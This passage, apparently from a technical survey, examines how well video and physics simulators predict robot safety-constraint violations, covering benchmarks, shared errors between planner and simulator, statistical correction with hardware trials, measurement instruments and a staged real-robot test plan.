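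*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring a video model to preserve policies' risk profile as well as their ranking and success. Its benchmark pairs generated rollouts with real ones and scores each from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or 3 requires the right outcome, and the score otherwise depends on how faithful the video is. The scale doesn't score violations separately, so it doesn't measure the risk profile directly.

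Their results also suggest that a general-purpose judge would do this poorly. When a vision-language model rated the physical quality of contacts, its ratings correlated slightly negatively (−0.11) with the benchmark score. A judge trained on human ratings did much better, exactly matching the human score on 88 per cent of more than 5,000 videos. A judge of violations would probably need to be trained on its own set of labelled examples.

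*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a risk profile. It compares how policies fail in seven video models and in a reference environment. One test uses pairs of similar scenes, such as a basket in two positions, between which a policy's success rate drops. On the pairs from RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots, 95.2 per cent of the video models' responses understated the drop. For example, if moving the basket cut the real success rate from 90 to 30 per cent, a video model might show a fall to only 75. A tester who relied on that model would overestimate how far the basket could safely move.

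### WorldOracle: replaying real actions

In a closed-loop test, the policy reacts to the generated images, so its actions in the video soon differ from those on the real robot. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the actions the same in *WorldOracle*. They recorded 335 episodes in which robots or human hands picked up fruit, hung towels, poured water and pulled drawers. They then gave each video model the first image and the recorded actions, and compared the video it generated with the recording. This is a paired test with reality as the reference, but it has only one action sequence per starting state.

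Most episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts, of which roughly 40 per cent fail. For each attempt, a vision-language model checks the last generated image against statements about the real outcome, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". A separate score measures how closely the arm and the handled object follow their real paths. The table gives both scores, from 0 to 100, for the five models tested on AgiBot's G2 robot. Two other models were tested only on human hands.

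| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full episode | Path, first 30 seconds | Path, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

The path score hides a large gap between the arm and the object. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The arm scored higher for every model and every kind of robot or hand. The recorded actions specify where the arm goes, whereas the object's motion depends on contact, which the model has to predict. Spills, drops and crushed objects also depend on contact, so the object score matters more for safety.

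All the models got worse over time because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. Cosmos 3 had the second-best overall score for the first 60 seconds, but IRASim had overtaken it by 70 seconds.

In one fruit-picking episode, the real gripper closed without grasping the fruit, but the generated video showed it holding the fruit. The opposite error occurred in a drawer episode, where the real robot closed every drawer but the video left one open, even though the arm in the video followed a path close to the real one.

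Duan and colleagues caution that the models differ in too many ways to identify the cause of GE-Sim 2.0's lead, and its underlying model had already been trained on data from an earlier AgiBot robot. They also tested the judge on 40 events by replacing the final image with one from before the outcome had changed, and the outcome score fell by 68 per cent on average. If every replacement image contradicted the new outcome, a perfect judge would have given zero, so this one probably accepted some wrong outcomes.

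### Why a bias towards success matters most

The outcome score averages over successful and failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often the model predicts success for an attempt that fails. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted these cases in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early, then executed each altered sequence from the same starting state to find its true outcome. In one set of simulated arm tasks, 484 altered sequences failed. A model fine-tuned only on the official training data predicted success for 80 per cent of them, and its predictions separated failures from successes no better than guessing.

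The likely cause is that most robot recordings show successes. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a case in which the real robot failed to lift a milk carton but the robot in the generated video lifted it cleanly, and attributes this to a learned expectation of success. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the success rate in the baseline model, y, roughly followed y = 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true rate. The baseline therefore overestimated the worst policies most. A policy that truly succeeded 10 per cent of the time would appear to succeed 18 per cent of the time, while one at 90 per cent would appear at 91.

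A video model that has seen few collisions may leave them out in the same way, and more testing won't correct this bias, because only random errors average out over many rollouts. As calculated earlier, 3,000 clean runs rule out a violation rate above about 0.1 per cent. If the video model shows only one in five real violations, the same runs rule out only rates above about 0.5 per cent, and the tester can't tell that the model omits the other four without real violations to compare.

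False alarms are easier to deal with than missed violations, because a tester who sees a violation in a video can check it on the real robot, as the Veo team did. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) treats the two errors as parallel, since an invented collision penalises a safe route and a missed one excuses a dangerous route. But the consequences differ, because an invented collision usually leads only to a detour.

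Training on failures can reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues added their altered sequences, both failures and successes, to the training data. Across four training runs, the share of failures predicted as successes fell from 80 per cent to between 30 and 43 per cent. In the run that reached 30 per cent, the share of successes predicted as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent. On a physical arm, the share of failures that looked like successes fell from 90 to 33 per cent.

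This share is not enough by itself to judge a model. On a harder set of tasks, the models predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of failures, but they also predicted failure for 99 per cent of successes. Because they rated nearly everything a failure, they couldn't have helped a planner choose.

### When the simulator and the planner share an error

Suppose a planner's world model and a video simulator were both trained on recordings in which no robot drove through a puddle. The planner predicts that the robot will cross a puddle at normal speed, and the generated video shows the same. A paired-candidate test would find perfect agreement, even though the real robot would slide into a wall.

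A short calculation shows how much this can hide. Say the planner misses a share p of the plans that violate a constraint, and the simulator misses the same share. If the correlation between their misses is c, both miss the violation in a share p² + c·p(1 − p) of these plans. The test finds only the planner's misses that the simulator catches. With p at 10 per cent, the planner makes 10 false-safe predictions for every 100 violating plans:

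| Correlation between the misses | Missed by both | Found by the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

When the planner and simulator share errors, search can make the problem worse, because the simulator will tend to misjudge the same plans that the search favours. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore calls for testing learned simulators under heavy optimisation, to see whether a policy can exploit visual artefacts or false contacts that the model generates.

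Physics simulators also make errors, such as the soft contacts described earlier. But those errors come from equations and approximations rather than the planner's training data, so they are less likely to coincide with the planner's own. A learned simulator is easiest to justify where no physics model exists and the aim is to find hazards, since a tester can confirm each one on hardware. A test that finds no hazards is much weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues, in their review of world-model safety, note that "no collision observed" supports a claim only about the system version, scenarios, environment, controller and amount of exposure tested, and here the environment is itself a learned model.

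To be independent of the planner, the simulator should learn from recordings the planner never saw, including executed failures, and should start from a different pretrained model. For example, RoboWorld's simulator is based on Wan 2.1, a publicly available video generator, so a planner built on Wan 2.1 might inherit some of the same mistakes. The judge should also be separate from the planner's cost predictor, and the tester should check the judge against recorded violations.

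Separate training makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out, so the tester should also measure them. This requires a set of plans whose real outcomes are known, including violations staged with soft or cheap props. If the planner and the simulator each miss 10 of 100 violating plans and their errors are independent, both would miss the same plan about once. Five or more shared misses would be a clear warning. The tester can also execute a random sample of the plans that both models rate safe. If 300 of these run without a violation, the earlier calculation would put the violation rate among such plans below about 1 per cent.

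A video model can also draw the images while a physics simulator tracks the state. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a driving system, OmniDreams, that generates the camera images inside the simulator AlpaSim, while AlpaSim's own services handle traffic and physics. The tester can then record violations from the simulated state, whatever the video model draws. This still requires a physics model of the scene, so it doesn't help a tester who has none for the towel or the soup.

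## How well do violations measured in simulation predict violations on real robots?

Suppose a tester runs the wheeled robot's planner in a physics simulator and finds violations in 2 per cent of runs, and that the world model rarely overestimates the distance to a circle by more than 4 centimetres. On a real robot, the wheels slip, so the violation rate may rise. The prediction error may also grow to 9 centimetres, which would make a 4-centimetre safety margin too narrow even if the robot commits no violations in its first week.

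The violation rate and the prediction error can change independently between simulation and hardware. A planner that drives more slowly on hardware may cause fewer violations while its predictions get worse. A world model trained on real recordings may predict better on the real robot than in the simulator, where the images differ from its training data.

Most published comparisons of simulated and real robots report task success, not the violation rate or a planner's prediction error. The studies below that did compare violations tested policies that choose each action directly, without predicting costs. They therefore provide evidence about the violation rate but little about a planner's prediction error.

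### Success rates in matched scenes

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy and ran the same navigation policies in both. At first, the simulated scores predicted the real ones poorly, partly because the simulated robot could slide along a wall after hitting it, and the policies had learned to use this as a shortcut. Changing the simulator's settings made its scores much more predictive. A separate constraint cost would have recorded these collisions.

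According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), SIMPLER (2024) estimated a robot arm's physical parameters and edited simulated images to look like the real scene. Its simulated ranking of policies matched the real one. *WorldEval* (2025) applied SIMPLER's techniques in RoboTwin, with a simulated robot of the same type as the real one, and found that the simulator tracked real results much less closely than a learned video model did. The video model was the paper's own method, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

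Newer tests reconstruct the whole scene from images. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success rates in its larger simulations. To match the starting positions, the software overlays the simulated image on the live camera image, and an operator moves the real objects until the two line up. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial system that replays the same actions in the reconstruction and on the robot. The company says its simulations predict which policies do better and where they fail, which is a weaker claim than saying they predict how often policies fail.

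Agreement between simulated and real results may also depend on the field. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tests in reconstructed scenes are at an early stage for robot arms with learned policies but have been substantially predictive in autonomous driving.

### When simulated violations were compared with real ones

*MANIGUARD* contains the most direct comparison of simulated and real violation rates. It tested three policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In the Clutter task, the arm must take an object from crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the Cabinet task, it must open a drawer without knocking over objects in the way. Each policy attempted each task in a familiar scene and in a changed one, where the target had a new colour or the objects had moved. Each combination of policy,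 task and scene had 30 runs in the simulator and 30 on a physical Franka arm. The table sums the results for the three policies.

| Task and scene | Simulated runs with a violation | Real runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Cabinet, familiar | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Cabinet, changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

More simulated runs would not have revealed the problem with Clutter. In the wider benchmark, four fine-tuned policies completed 3,300 simulated Clutter runs without a violation. By the earlier calculation for records with no violations, that rules out a simulated violation rate above about 0.1 per cent, yet 59 per cent of the real runs in the changed scene contained a violation.

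In the familiar Cabinet scene, total violations were similar in simulation and on the real arm, but the counts for individual policies differed. The three policies had 6, 9 and 12 violations in simulation and 4, 4 and 21 on the real arm. In the changed scene, the simulator ranked the policies in the opposite order from the real arm, with 4, 6 and 9 violations in simulation and 19, 14 and 4 on the real arm. A tester who used the simulator to pick the safest policy for that scene would have picked the one with the most real violations.

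Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between simulated and real values was 0.91 for task success and 0.09 for violations. With only 12 points, the 95 per cent interval for the violation correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The share of runs that were both successful and safe had a correlation of 0.88. Much of that agreement probably comes from task success, because a policy that cannot do the task scores low on this measure in both settings, however safely it behaves.

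Two differences weaken the comparison. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and the operator judged each hardware run, while automatic monitors checked contacts and object positions in the simulator. Some of the gap could therefore come from a difference in what counted as toppling, but 53 against 0 is hard to explain by labeling alone.

The same kinds of violation occurred in the simulator and on the real arm. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening the drawer in both. The simulator was more useful for finding what could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

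Navigation robots show a smaller gap. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a policy on a simulated TurtleBot3 and ran it on a physical Clearpath Jackal, a different wheeled robot. The collision rate was 1.7 per cent in simulation and 8 per cent over 500 real trials (95 per cent interval about 6 to 11 per cent). The simulated rate is less certain because it varied by 4.9 points between training runs.

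He and colleagues also computed a safety rate, the closest measure in these studies to a predicted cost. For each state on a recorded route, they calculated the range of actions the policy might output if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They tried nine actions from that range in a simple motion model and rated the state safe if none led to a collision within one control interval. The share of states rated safe was 99.1 per cent in simulation and 99.2 per cent on the real robot, although collisions were almost five times as common on the robot.

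He and colleagues interpret the stable safety rate as evidence that the policy keeps its margins on hardware. It could also mean that the rating does not capture whatever caused the extra collisions. They mention actuation delay as a difficulty of the real robot, and a rating that uses a simple motion model over a single interval could easily fail to account for it. Even in the real episodes that ended in a collision, 91 per cent of states were rated safe. Many of those ratings may have been correct, since a state several seconds before a crash can be safe for the next interval. Deciding between the two interpretations would require the rating and the outcome for each state.

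### Allowing for the gap during training

A common way to prepare a policy for hardware is domain randomisation, which trains it in many copies of the simulator with different friction, mass and other settings. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, show why a policy that meets its cost limit this way can still exceed it on the robot. They prove that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average of [γL/(1 − γ)] · D

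D is the distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state in reality, L is how steeply the expected future cost changes with the robot's state, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99, the simulator is wrong by 1 centimetre per step, and moving the robot by 1 metre changes its expected future cost by at most 2. The real cost can then exceed the simulated cost by up to 99 × 2 × 0.01, or about 2. For comparison, staying inside a circle forever gives a cost of 100.

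The tester cannot know D without real data. SPiDR replaces D with how much differently configured simulators disagree about the next state, and adds a multiple of this disagreement to the cost during training. Like UNISafe's disagreement score, this penalty misses errors that all the models share, such as when every simulator omits a loose carpet.

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on a small race car (five trials) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten trials). Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots. Policies trained with SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. The limit applies only to the average cost, and five or ten trials are too few to establish a low violation rate.

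*OopsieVerse* (2026) estimates damage to objects in simulation and uses the estimates to filter the recorded episodes from which a robot arm learns. It reports that execution on a real Panda arm was 60 per cent safer than with unfiltered data. The policy trained on unfiltered data often spilled water on a laptop or pushed a fragile bottle off a shelf. This shows that filtering by simulated damage can make real behaviour safer, but not that the simulated damage rate matches the real one.

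*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) needs careful reading because it uses "sim-to-real" for transfer between simulators. It evaluates a deployment test on PointGoal1 and other standard benchmarks, with a simulated environment standing in for the real one. Its theory is still relevant to real robots. The bound on how much data the deployment test needs rises with a larger gap between simulation and reality, or a smaller margin below the limit in simulation. For example, showing that a violation rate is below 5 per cent takes roughly 200 runs if the true rate is 3 per cent, but about 1,000 if it is 4 per cent.

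### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, uses a small number of hardware trials to measure the simulator's bias and then removes that bias from a large number of simulated trials:

1. Draw n + N test situations at random from the conditions the robot will face, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy in all the simulated copies and score each run.
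3. Choose n of the situations at random, set them up physically and run the real robot in them.
4. In each of these n pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is the correction, which the paper calls the rectifier.
5. Add the correction to the average of all the simulated scores.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for the result, using a method that assumes only that the scores lie between fixed limits.

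As a formula, with Yᵢ for the real score and fᵢ for the simulated one,

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ

where the first sum covers the n pairs and the second covers every simulated run.

In an invented example, a tester simulates the wheeled robot in 1,000 floor layouts and finds violations in 55, or 5.5 per cent. The tester then builds 100 of these layouts, chosen at random, and runs the real robot in them. The real robot commits violations in 10 of the 100, and the simulated robot did so in 6. Adding the difference of 4 percentage points to the simulated rate gives an estimate of 9.5 per cent for the real robot.

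Combining simulated and hardware trials narrows the interval around the real robot's estimated violation rate. Suppose that, in 100 layouts tested both in simulation and on hardware, both robots violate the constraint in five, only the real one does in another five, and only the simulated one does in one. The estimate is then accurate to about 5 percentage points either way, compared with 6 from the hardware trials alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take nearly 150 hardware trials.

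The saving depends on how often the real and simulated violations occur in the same layouts. In every row below, 10 of the 100 real runs and 6 of the paired simulated runs contain a violation, and only the overlap changes. The last column assumes unlimited simulation.

| Layouts where both violate | Layouts where only one does | Hardware-only trials for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 234 |
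| 5 | 6 | 154 |
| 4 | 8 | 115 |
| 3 | 10 | 91 |
| 0 | 16 | 57 |

Each layout where the simulator and the real robot disagree adds noise to the correction. More simulation cannot remove this noise, because the correction is computed only from layouts run on both. For rare violations, the simulator helps only if at least slightly more than half of its violations also happen on the real robot. Below that, the tester would do better to use the hardware results alone.

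If a simulator shows no violations, as in the Clutter task, every fᵢ is 0 and the formula reduces to the average of the real runs. The 3,300 simulated runs would then contribute nothing to the estimate.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm that picked up toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of extra simulations. They scored partial task success, not violations. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the hardware trials needed by more than 25 per cent. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 per cent. When they removed the hardest starting position from the second test, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The remaining positions were all fairly easy, and the simulator could not predict the small differences between them. If a planner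 rarely breaks its constraint, its violations may also vary too little for the simulator to predict.

Using the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot made the paired runs agree better, as did replacing each simulated run with the average of 20 runs from slightly different positions inside a 2-centimetre square. The averaging would help in the circle task, where a centimetre can determine whether the robot grazes the edge.

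The random choice in step 3 is hard to stick to in safety tests, because a tester will want to skip the layouts where the simulator shows a crash. Suppose that only one of the simulator's six paired violations also happens in reality. If the tester leaves out those six layouts, the real robot commits 9 violations in the other 94, the correction rises to 9.6 points, and the estimate is 15 per cent instead of 9.5, because the skipped layouts would have exposed the simulator's false alarms. Keeping those layouts and making them harmless is better.

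### What counts as ground truth on a real robot

No sensor on a real robot returns a constraint cost, so the tester has to construct one from measurements.

| Instrument | What it measures | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture (cameras that track reflective markers) | Positions of the robot and marked objects, often to about a millimetre | Hidden or badly placed markers; soft or unmarked objects |
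| Force and torque sensor | Load at one point, usually the wrist | Misses contact at the elbow; confuses the gripper's own weight and acceleration with contact |
| Contact skin | Touch on the covered surface | Gaps in coverage; light touches below the threshold; false signals when the skin bends |
| Human labels | Events that are hard to define, such as a spill | Missed brief contacts; inconsistent standards; knowledge of which policy is running |

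Timing errors affect all of these. If the tracking data arrive 50 milliseconds late and the robot drives at 1 metre per second, the recorded position is 5 centimetres behind the true one, which is more than the 4-centimetre margin in the example. A tester can measure the delay by tapping the robot and comparing when each instrument registers the tap.

Labelling errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent, and an operator misses one violation in five and wrongly flags one clean run in 100. The recorded rate would be about 1.8 per cent, with 0.8 points from real violations and 0.99 from false ones, so more than half of the recorded violations would be false. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* notes that manual scoring is tedious and introduces bias. A second person could measure that bias by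 scoring the videos without knowing which policy was running.

The simulator's labels should define a violation the same way the hardware tests do. If the hardware rule is "more than 5 newtons at the wrist", the tester should apply it to the simulated wrist too, instead of using the simulator's exact list of contacts.

### Collecting real violations without damage

The circles in the Goal tasks are easy to reproduce. The tester can stick printed circles to the floor and use motion capture to check whether the robot's centre is inside one. The robot can drive through them as often as necessary. A virtual hazard that exists only in the tracking software also works, but a planner with a camera can't see it unless the tester draws it into the images, which would then not be entirely real.

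Foam blocks can replace solid obstacles, but they change how the scene looks and how objects react. A collision with foam therefore shows that contact happened but not how severe it would have been with a solid obstacle.

Driving at half speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter, but it also makes errors that grow with speed harder to detect. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, a robot travels 10 centimetres before it reacts at 1 metre per second, but only 2.5 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second. The absence of violations at low speed is therefore weak evidence about full speed, and the tester has to raise the speed in steps.

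The tester can also log the planner's proposed plans without executing them, while a person drives the robot. This shows which plans the planner would choose, but not what would have happened if the robot had followed them. To check predictions against real outcomes, the tester can have the world model predict distances for the actions the person took, then compare them with distances measured by motion capture. This comparison probably makes the model look more accurate than it would be on the planner's own plans, because the planner's search did not choose the actions.

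*Agentic RSR* (2026) describes a robot-side guard for the first autonomous runs. It checks the camera calibration, limits the robot's actions and workspace, and blocks any action outside those limits. A test of the planner should log every blocked action as a separate outcome. If the guard intervenes in 30 of 100 runs, the absence of violations is a result of the planner and the guard together.

A physical robot cannot return exactly to a saved state, so replaying many candidates is impractical. Testers can overlay a saved image on the camera picture, as in the Gaussian-splatting study, to restore the starting state closely enough to repeat it a few times. They can then execute the selected plan and a few rejected ones to get at least a rough estimate of false-unsafe predictions. Cao and Bansal made a similar compromise in their hardware test of safety filters by replaying recorded action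 sequences.

### A staged test

In the following sequence, each stage can give a result that stops the next stage from being run. The robot's owner accepts violations in at most 2 per cent of runs. The planner uses the 4-centimetre margin, which should hold for 95 per cent of selected plans. These numbers would differ for another robot.

1. **Simulator.** Run the paired-candidate test on selected plans, with true states hidden from the planner. Stop if the upper end of the interval for the violation rate is above 2 per cent, or if the planner often finds no plan that meets its margin.
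2. **Altered simulator.** Repeat the test with different friction, delays, lighting and camera positions. Stop if any setting that the real robot could plausibly meet pushes the violation rate above the limit.
3. **Logging on the real robot.** A person drives while the world model scores the actions. Stop if its distance error exceeds 4 centimetres in more than ten of 100 independent runs, which would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if the margin still had its 95 per cent coverage.
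4. **Printed circles at low speed.** The planner drives, with the guard active. If the simulated rate was 1 per cent, four or more violations in 100 runs would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so four violations stop the test. So does frequent intervention by the guard.
5. **Foam obstacles, up to full speed.** Choose the layouts at random from those already simulated, and calculate the corrected violation rate. Stop if the upper end of its interval is above 2 per cent. If the simulated and real violations rarely coincide, use the hardware runs alone and plan for more of them.
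6. **Restricted operation.** The robot works among real obstacles in a closed area, with a person at the stop button. Stop after any violation that the planner had predicted to be safe, and find out which part of the prediction was wrong before continuing.

The third stage is the safest place to discover that the prediction error has grown, because the planner's mistakes can't cause a collision there. If the error is 9 centimetres instead of 4, the tester should widen the margin and go back to the first stage, because the wider margin will change which plans the planner selects. The tester also has to start again from the first stage after retraining the world model. A new floor surface or a replaced camera leaves the planner unchanged, but the tester has to repeat the hardware stages because the old error measurements no longer apply.
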